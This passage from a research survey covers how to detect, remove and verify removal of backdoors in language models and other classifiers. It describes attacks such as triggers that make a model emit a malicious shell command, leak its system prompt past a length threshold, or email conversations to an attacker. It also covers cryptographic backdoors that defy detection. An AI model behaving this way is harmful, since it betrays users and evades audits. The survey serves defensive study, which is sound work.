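The columns of *U* are directions the adapter writes to, and those of *V* are directions it reads from. Fu and Gao also tested a simpler version that orthogonalises only *B*, with a separate direction for each weight matrix. Their main backdoor made the model output a malicious shell command when triggered by a code comment. Removing one direction per matrix lowered the ASR to 0% in six of seven model configurations, including Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, the backdoor was spread over all eight dimensions of the adapter, and the exact trigger still worked every time.

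Fu and Gao got the same 0% without using the trigger, by measuring the direction with polite phrases such as "thank you" added to ordinary prompts. An adapter this narrow usually has one dominant output direction, and *B* amplifies its input along that direction. The second-strongest direction here was typically two thirds as strong as the first, and at that ratio almost any change to the prompt shows up mainly along the first. In their smallest model, the direction from polite phrases had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with the adapter's strongest direction.

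This procedure is an exception to the rule that a defender must elicit the backdoor before editing it, but it can also remove harmless behavior, because it finds whatever the adapter does most strongly. Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had taught a model to give short answers. The average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the original model's 141. They recommend screening an adapter for signs of a backdoor before editing it.

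The type of trigger also matters. When the trigger was a double-negative sentence structure, removing one direction left an ASR of 54.2%. Removing six of the eight directions from both matrices lowered the ASR to 0%, but also removed about two thirds of the magnitude of *B*.

To test whether the smaller cuts had removed the backdoor or only blocked it, Fu and Gao trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR returned to 100% in the model with one direction removed and to 97.2% and 91.7% in two versions of Li and Kim's projection, while the original model without an adapter was still at 0%. Something in the edited weights had made the backdoor easier to relearn, although the original model also reached 100% after a second pass. Removing the six directions from both matrices eliminated the difference after one pass, but the ASR still rose after the second. Most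 of these tests used only 12 prompts.

Fu and Gao also report that NEEDLE failed on their smallest model, leaving an ASR of 27.5% across 20 different suffixes. The version they tested removes only the part of the backdoor direction that is perpendicular to ordinary behaviour and leaves the overlap in place, whereas the formula by Kim and colleagues sets the whole backdoor projection to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the weaker version would set the second row of *W* to zero, but the component would still write 0.6 times its first output along *b*. Still, the result shows that backdoor and ordinary directions overlap heavily in an adapter with only eight dimensions, which would make any selective cut difficult.

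An adapter's user normally has the original model, which can partly make up for not knowing the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the refusal directions of the adapted model with those of the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters moved these directions much further than one clean adapter did. One clean adapter is a small control group, though, and a harmless adapter that changes how a model refuses might look just as suspicious. Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

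### Diluting the backdoor with clean weights

A defender who can't tell which part of the weights carries the backdoor can weaken everything that the suspect training added. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) calls this knowledge dilution. It considers a user who sends a model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the returned model. The user trains a small adapter on 5% to 10% of the clean data and merges the resulting clean model with the suspect one.

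The simplest kind of merge is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{merged}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suspect}+\alpha\,\theta_{clean}.$$

With α at 0.5, a change found only in the suspect model shrinks by half, while a change that both models learned from the task stays at nearly full strength. A backdoor often has to make the target response more likely than every alternative, so weakening it by half may be enough to stop it. Fine-mixing used a similar idea but replaced a random selection of weights and then fine-tuned the model.

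Lethe also uses a program that picks out keywords in the user's prompt, looks up neutral definitions and adds them to the prompt, so that the trigger makes up less of the input. For example, it would add definitions of "AI" and "education" to a prompt about AI in education. This step has to run on every prompt, so the merged weights alone don't provide its protection.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models against eight attacks, including some with several triggers and some triggered by a style or topic. They report that it outperformed eight other defences and lowered the ASR by 98% in the best case. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target response, but the clean model must not contain the backdoor. Both models descend from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in both, and averaging them would leave it at full strength.

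### What happens when the direction comes from a guess

A defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean version of the model could try to guess the backdoor's direction from what a backdoor is likely to do. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, from which uploaders have removed the direction that makes a model refuse. These models all differ from their originals, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

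The researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They built one direction from the six questions in an Anthropic post about detecting sleeper agents with probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. Building this direction required no knowledge of the trigger, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the researchers point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger.

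Steering pushes every prompt by the same amount, whether or not the backdoor is active, while orthogonalisation removes only what the model writes along a direction. *Ghost Hunt* therefore does not directly test NEEDLE with a guessed direction, but orthogonalisation also depends on how accurate the direction is. If the angle between the guess and the real direction is φ, a fraction sin φ of the backdoor's shift remains after the cut. A guess 30 degrees off leaves half of the shift, and one 60 degrees off leaves 87%. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one and leaves almost all of the shift.

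The probe's direction may have failed because it represents something other than the backdoor. A probe can detect bad behaviour from any signal that accompanies it, and changing that signal need not change the behaviour. In a benchmark of detection methods, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that the activation vectors for backdoors consistently differ from those for bad behaviour without a trigger. A direction built from general questions about bad behaviour might therefore be far from the backdoor's direction, even if it represents bad behaviour accurately.

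Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Kim and colleagues included maths problems and instruction-following tasks that require written answers, so their estimate of NEEDLE's side effects is more trustworthy than one based on MMLU and ARC alone.

If a whole model has no clean counterpart, a precise edit therefore still requires eliciting the backdoor first. In the same benchmark, no technique did this reliably, and searches tended to turn up jailbreaks instead, as they had for Hughes and colleagues.

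## Can an attacker build a backdoor that these methods cannot elicit?

An attacker who sets a model's weights directly can, in theory, build a backdoor that no feasible search will activate. The proofs rely on the same kind of assumption as the security of digital signatures. An attacker who can only poison training data has much less power, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples, but can still plant a trigger that a given removal method was not designed to find.

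### Input length as a trigger

A language model has to track the order of its tokens, so it processes their positions as well as their identities. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used this to plant backdoors that activate when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens, falls within a range of lengths, or has one exact length. A prompt that triggers such a backdoor need not contain any unusual word, style or topic.

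They first tested four open models on sorting news items by topic. The ASR was above 96% for every model and every type of length trigger, while a clean model gave the attacker's label to 25% of such inputs. In a more harmful version, the backdoored model revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The threshold was 64 tokens, but the change was gradual. The model leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67.

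A long conversation can also activate the backdoor without anyone supplying a trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a model so that, once a conversation grows long enough, it writes a command that emails the conversation to an attacker. The model wrote the command in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 trials at 700 tokens or more.

To find out what the model was responding to, researchers took prompts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time. Doubling the gaps between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The trigger is therefore the distance between tokens as the model computes it. A defender who knew this could activate the backdoor with a short prompt.

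The system-prompt backdoor partly survived further training. Wen and colleagues planted it with coding data and then fine-tuned the model to classify news. The ASR fell to about 40%, and the model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that was clean before fine-tuning. This result covers only one backdoor and one later task, but it fits the earlier finding that clean training on other subjects weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. The drop in ASR would depend heavily on how many of the news items were longer than 64 tokens, because a long item with a correct answer directly contradicts the backdoor.

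Wen and colleagues also mixed clean examples of the trigger length into the poisoned training data. When they raised the number of these examples from 20 to 100, the attack success rate of the exact-length trigger fell from 96.88% to 78.12%, while the threshold trigger's fell only from 97.96% to 94.90%.

### Which assumptions does a length trigger break?

Many defences assume that the trigger is a piece of text that someone can find, delete or insert. This assumption fails when the backdoor is triggered by a prompt reaching a certain length. ONION, a filter that deletes improbable words, still left an attack success rate of 90.5% at its strictest setting. Even that small reduction was accidental, because the deletions shortened the average prompt from 100 to 89.9 tokens and took some prompts below the threshold. Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring text in what the model has memorised,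 but a length trigger has no such text. A search that inserts candidate phrases into short prompts would never reach the threshold.

BAIT, which searches for the target response, also failed to flag the backdoored models. It may have failed because the target in that test was an ordinary topic label, not because of the length trigger. BAIT works best on long, unusual responses. The system-prompt backdoor would be a fairer test because its response always begins with the same sentence.

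That fixed opening also satisfies SANDE's first requirement. A defender who had seen the leak could train a parrot prompt to produce the opening sentence and then overwrite the parrot. But the parrot is only a few vectors at the front of a prompt and hardly changes its length, so it would have to trigger the response by something other than length, and the repair might not carry over to long prompts. Wen and colleagues tested only filtering and detection, so how SANDE, BEEAR or a dummy backdoor would affect a length trigger is still unknown.

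A repair may be able to use the model's activations. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the last token's activations at each layer. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The score stayed at 1.0 at every layer of the backdoored model but fell to 0.90 by layer 34 of the clean model, as the clean model discarded length information it no longer needed.

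OSFT becomes easier if the defender suspects that prompt length is the trigger, because the defender can train on correct answers to prompts of many lengths without any search. Wen and colleagues do not claim that their backdoor is undetectable, and they suggest comparing a model's answers to similar prompts of different lengths. The difficulty is thinking to check length. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that activates only when a prompt contains a trigger word and passes a length threshold. A scanner that tried the right word in short prompts could wrongly rule that word out.

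### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

An attacker who builds the model can go much further. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The classifier performs well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

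Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every test *A* that runs in a feasible amount of time gives nearly the same results on both:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here *n* measures security, such as the length of the key, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if *A* may only send inputs to the classifier and read the answers, and white-box undetectable, a much stronger property, if *A* may also read all the weights.

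The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company builds a signature check into the classifier, so only an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

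Under this assumption, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with the weights, so trigger inversion fails however well it is tuned. Seeing the attacker's triggered inputs doesn't help either, because knowing the signature on one message doesn't make it easier to sign another.

However, the construction is only black-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights, so an owner who found it could remove it even if they could never elicit the backdoor.

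Fine-tuning might not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent would not change this network, so clean fine-tuning, OSFT and SANDE's elimination stage would all do nothing. The owner would surely notice that training had no effect, and could instead train a new model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. Those prompts would almost never contain a valid signature. Training a new model would take far more computation than a repair.

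The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer of random weights in which training fits only the output layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the result from an honestly trained model would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the change and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor can be made to survive gradient descent.

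*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) extended cryptographic backdoors to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic operations directly into the weights. The aim was a backdoor that a defender can't feasibly activate without the key, even with full access to the model. The attacker must be able to write the weights, as someone who uploads a finished model to a sharing site can.

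### Why poisoned data gives an attacker less control

An attacker who can only post text on the web supplies some of the training examples but doesn't control the weights or the random numbers used in training. The model has to learn the backdoor from those examples during the developer's own training. Kaneko proves that this limits how well such a backdoor can hide its trigger.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* should activate the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker provides a sample *S* of *m* inputs labelled according to *V*, by pairing triggered inputs with the target response and the others with normal answers. Suppose that training on *S* produces a model that activates when it should, and only then, with an error rate of at most ε. The function

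$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x),$$

where *B* checks whether the trained model gives the target response to *x*, then predicts *V* with the same error rate. Training has therefore learned the attacker's rule. A defender with *m* labelled examples of their own could run the same training and learn it too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning can't plant it in the first place.

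Kaneko tested this with 10,000 triggered examples on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, an attacker's model learned to respond to the trigger, and a defender's model learned to detect whether an input contained it. The table shows both models' accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
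| One number in a list of 16, at a secret position, is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers has a large remainder | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

On the weighted sum, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, but they had memorised many of these without learning a rule that worked on new ones. With only 16 numbers, the weighted sum is hard to learn by gradient descent, which a poisoner depends on, but not by every possible algorithm.

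The theorem is of limited practical help to a defender because it assumes they already have labelled examples of the trigger, and a defender with those can usually try OSFT straight away. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and that detecting a backdoor, activating it for the first time and removing it are separate problems. A model can easily learn a fixed trigger of 20 random letters from poisoned text, but a defender trying to guess it would face about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings. A defender who has never seen the trigger needs the model to leak it, for example through the memorised training data that Microsoft's scanner extracts.

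The proof also requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the training inputs to a secret key. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack has achieved cryptographic hardness in this way.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows a particular method may be able to defeat it without cryptography, by designing the backdoor around the method's assumptions. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Zhan and colleagues did this when they built a coding agent's backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning.

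One of Kaneko's experiments shows how an attacker might make trigger inversion harder. The backdoor activated only if a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten strings. The defender knew the target response and used PICCOLO, an inversion method for text classifiers, to propose inputs that might activate the backdoor. The defender then labelled each input by whether the model gave the target response, and trained on these labels.

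With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender usually needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. A defender with correct labels matched the attacker at every size, so the hard part was finding inputs that activated the backdoor.

The obvious weakness of the removal methods is their stand-in for the trigger, such as SANDE's parrot, BEEAR's perturbation or a dummy backdoor. An adaptive attacker would try to make the real trigger affect the model differently from the stand-in. An attacker who trains the model can measure its activations and add a penalty for similarity, while one who only supplies training text depends on the developer's training to produce the difference. A convincing test of a removal method would therefore include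 both kinds of attacker, give them the method's code, and check whether the backdoored models are still useful enough for anyone to adopt.

### When can a defender recognise a trigger as it arrives?

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

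1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from a class *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must say which.

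The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender's strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could pick it before choosing *f*, they could start from a function that gives an odd answer on that input and "backdoor" it by replacing the odd answer with a normal one, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

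With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, VC(*F*), measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which *F* contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender can achieve this confidence by learning new functions from small random samples of the suspect function's answers. Most samples miss the few altered inputs, so a majority vote of the new functions usually gives the clean answer for the input in question. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender rejects the input.

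This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers almost any practical program. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs an obfuscated version came from. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense.

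Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree determines its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion follows a given path of 30 questions, so a backdoor that rarely activates has to involve a long path. The defender can check for this by counting the questions on the path an input takes.

These results apply to a setting very different from that of language models. An attacker who plants "Current year 2023" chooses the trigger rather than drawing it at random, and a language model outputs text rather than a single bit. The VC dimension of a large network is also enormous. If it equalled the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 7 billion inputs.

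### Correcting the answer without finding the backdoor

A defender could also try to make the answers safe without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method, which averages a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its answers to every input near the chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

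In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this weakness by querying the model on inputs that may be far from the original one. They illustrate the principle with a program that adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

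A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values are close to a linear function of the input. The defender draws a random line through the suspect input and picks two other points on it at random, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on average will probably be right at both points, and a linear function's values at those points determine its value at the suspect input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many features the input has, and the defender needs no labelled data.

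The guarantee holds for any backdoor, including one that nobody can detect, because it depends on the true relationship between inputs and answers rather than the model. But the conditions are strict. For linear functions, the inputs must be spread uniformly over a bounded convex region, and small errors can grow. In the basic version, guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 for an input with 1,000 features requires a model accurate to within 0.000005 on almost all inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

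The method for linear functions leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains for anyone who uses the model without the correction. For language models, the larger obstacle is that the task lacks a suitable structure. The sum of two numbers follows from other sums, but how to boil an egg doesn't follow from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave broader families of tasks and methods that use the model's weights to future work.

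## How can anyone tell that a backdoor is gone?

Researchers usually judge a repair by testing the attacker's trigger and measuring the remaining ASR. A low ASR is evidence about that trigger, but the owner of a repaired model wants to know more. "The backdoor is gone" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | Many triggered prompts, several sampled answers to each, and scoring that recognises a reworded response |
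| Variants of the trigger do not work either | A search through altered triggers, with the same search on a clean model for comparison |
| The link is erased, not merely masked | Brief retraining on a few poisoned examples, again compared with a clean model |
| No other backdoor remains | No direct test exists; trials on other models can only show how often the repair method misses a backdoor |

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, for example, may have stopped approximate versions of the trigger from activating the backdoor while the exact trigger still worked. The owner of a downloaded model rarely knows the trigger, so they can't test even the narrowest claim directly. Most of the evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors and know what to look for.

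### What can a tester conclude from 99 prompts?

Suppose a repaired model gives the target response to none of *n* triggered prompts. If its true ASR were *p*, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The table applies this to test sizes from studies discussed earlier, assuming no successes.

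| Triggered tests | Where researchers used about this many | Highest ASR compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Most of Fu and Gao's adapter tests | 22% |
| 17 | The insecure-code test of BEEAR | 16% |
| 99 | *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | Bouger and colleagues | 0.3% |

A single success among 99 prompts raises the bound to about 4.7%. Even a 3% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying: if every attempt has that chance, 32 attempts produce at least one success 62% of the time. The bound also describes an average over prompts, but an attacker can often choose the prompt. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor worked about one time in six on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest.

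These figures don't measure how the model responds to other triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, ordered triggers of three words. At 1,000 prompts per second, trying each one once would take about 4,000 years. A random sample of a million triggers has one chance in 125 million of including a particular one. If all million fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three triggers in a million work. An attacker needs only one working trigger, and this limit still allows for about 375 million.

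A random search is more likely to succeed if inexact versions of the trigger also work. If a thousand versions work, the chance of finding at least one in a million random tries rises to about one in 125,000. Guided searches do better because they use gradients or, like Microsoft's scanner, text the model has memorised. But even a complete search of three-word triggers would miss backdoors triggered by a style, topic or prompt length.

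### When the scoring misses the backdoor

Bouger and colleagues scored the fixed-phrase backdoors by searching the output for the exact strings "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". If a repair changed the response to "My name is Bob", the measured ASR would fall to 0% even though the trigger still controlled what the model writes. This doesn't affect their main finding about these phrases, that most of the other removals left them active, but it would matter in a study that reported success. Their test for the letter-case backdoors is equally strict, since the output had to be entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. One lowercase letter in a continuation otherwise in capitals would make it count as normal.

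They also generated only 25 tokens per prompt and always took the most probable next token. If a repair lowered the probability of the target's first token from 0.99 to 0.45 on every prompt and raised that of a normal first token to 0.50, this method would give an ASR of 0%. Software that samples from the probabilities would still begin the target in 45% of answers. Reporting the probability of the target response alongside the ASR would reveal this. It should be compared with the probability under a clean model, which also gives the target some small probability.

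Keyword scoring can overcount or undercount successful attacks. With the refusal phrases used in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, gibberish counts as a successful attack, and an answer that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal.

To avoid relying on any particular wording, a tester could show a judge pairs of answers, one to a prompt with the trigger and one to the same prompt without it, and ask which is which. If the trigger no longer has any effect, the judge should be right about half the time. Some triggers legitimately change the answer, as a mention of the year might, so the tester would need to repeat the comparison with a clean model. The judge may be another language model, as long as people check a sample of its decisions.

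### Do altered triggers bring the backdoor back?

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, studied image classifiers that removal methods had apparently cleaned. They looked for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on many images. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested one attacker who could read the repaired model's weights and another who could only submit images and see the scores, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

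The table shows average ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. FT-SAM, SAU and FST are newer methods based on fine-tuning.

| Removal method | Original trigger | Altered trigger, using the weights | Altered trigger, using queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
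| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Much of the Neural Cleanse row isn't reactivation, because the method had failed outright on four of the seven attacks. The last four rows look more alarming because the original trigger had almost stopped working there.

However, small changes to an image can also fool a classifier that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' search using the weights succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models of the same type, compared with an average of 93.9% on the repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a general weakness of image classifiers. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the search using the weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean models and 71.0% on repaired ones. Averaged over four combinations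 of model and dataset, the rates were 61.7% and 79.3%.

The repaired models were therefore easier to attack than clean ones, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained. Without the comparison with clean models, a reader would attribute the whole 93.9% to the backdoor. Tests of language models need the same control because a search that produces harmful answers may have found an ordinary jailbreak rather than the backdoor. A tester should run the search with the same budget on a clean model and report the difference.

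### Does the model relearn the backdoor too easily?

If a repair only masks the link between trigger and response, a little further training may restore it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each repaired model for five passes on 1,000 images. Most of these were clean, and the poisoned ones numbered less than 1% of those that had planted the backdoor.

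Every practical removal method tested lost most of its benefit. The average ASR returned to about 82% for a neuron-pruning method and about 85% for FST, which had both been among the best at lowering it. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the poisoned images alone were too few to teach the backdoor.

Models trained to give the correct label despite the attacker's real trigger also resisted relearning the backdoor. This method, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, is the classifier version of OSFT. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, the average ASR was 1.3% after exact purification and 2.2% after the retraining. A method that used a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one was much less robust. If language models behave the same way, OSFT should withstand relearning better than SANDE, whose parrot prompt is also a substitute for the real trigger.

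To find out why, Min and colleagues examined models that lie between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

As *t* falls from 1 to 0, the mixture moves back towards the backdoored model. With most repairs, the ASR had risen above 20% by the time *t* was somewhat below 0.5. After exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model supplied more than 80% of the mixture. The weaker repairs apparently stopped at the low-ASR weights nearest the backdoored model, from which a few training steps could restore the backdoor.

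Their proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, still trains on reconstructed triggers but calculates each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model:

$$\widetilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}.$$

The number ρ sets how far back that point is. The backdoor is stronger there, so the training can keep correcting it even after the ASR at *W* has fallen. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the average ASR was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. The researchers left language models to future work.

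They also showed that an attacker can exploit what remains of the backdoor without changing the weights. They trained a small network to alter each image so that the repaired model would respond as the retrained one did. The alterations raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points. The first version also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for alterations that worked on a model that had undergone exact purification. The later finding that the alterations did not work on clean models is therefore partly a result of this penalty. On models repaired by a different method, the alterations achieved an average ASR of only 32.1%.

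The closest counterparts in language models discussed so far gave different results. After a small cut, Fu and Gao's adapters relearned the backdoor faster than the original model learned it, but the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' Llama model did not return after clean DPO.

Relearning tests are harder to interpret in language models because clean models also learn quickly. Fu and Gao's original model had caught up by its second pass, so testing only then would have shown no difference. A tester should therefore record the ASR every few steps and compare how many examples each model needs to reach, say, 50%. If a clean model needs 40 and the repaired one needs 10, something in the repaired weights makes the backdoor easier to learn. It may not be the attacker's link, because OSFT itself teaches the model about the trigger phrase. To see how much of the difference comes from the repair,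 the tester could apply OSFT to a clean model and then train it on the same poisoned examples.

Masking a backdoor instead of removing it matters more if the model will be trained again. Fine-tuning on data from the same contaminated source could restore the backdoor with far fewer poisoned examples than the attacker originally needed. If the owner never trains the model again, it may be enough that no input activates the backdoor.

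### What happened when teams competed to find planted triggers?

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether participants could recover triggers from a language model when they knew the target responses. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge from the participants' point of view. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Each method could run for at most two days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

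The organisers scored how closely the model's output for a submitted trigger matched the target. They also scored how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and called this recall. They compared texts with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Each planted trigger received the BLEU score of the submission that matched it best, and recall was the average of these scores. Recall therefore measures similarity, and a value of 0.17 doesn't mean that a team found 17% of the triggers.

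The winning team scored 0.987 for forcing the targets but 0.167 for recall. Sentences sampled at random from text similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because some word sequences match by chance. The search could make the model produce almost any target, but the triggers it found resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates these results and hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

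Maloyan and colleagues tried several search objectives that might favour planted triggers over accidental ones, but none did. Starting from a planted trigger, the search could easily find a nearby string that forced the target more strongly. A search that keeps the strongest string will therefore tend to discard the real trigger even if it finds it. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, but only partly succeeded.

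One team found a working string for one target much faster when it started from a known trigger for another, even when the texts had nothing in common. This fits the idea behind dummy backdoors, that planted backdoors share something inside the model. But the 1,000 backdoors in this case all came from one fine-tuning run, while a defender's dummy comes from a separate run.

Given these results, finding a string that forces a repaired model to produce the target doesn't show that the repair failed, since many such strings never had any connection with the planted triggers. Finding none would be more informative, but only if the same search succeeds on the model before the repair. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research problems for AI agents, includes a similar contest on models that write code. It limits triggers to ten tokens and requires each to work across many coding requests, which should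 rule out some accidental strings. It uses the same two scores, so it could show whether the stricter conditions bring the scores closer together.

### What can activations and weights show?

A tester can also look inside the model for remains of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then compared their activity on triggered images across models. Let $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ be the similarity at layer *l* between the repaired and the backdoored model, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between a clean and the backdoored model. $S_{A,A}^{(l)}$ compares the backdoored model with itself. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over *N* layers:

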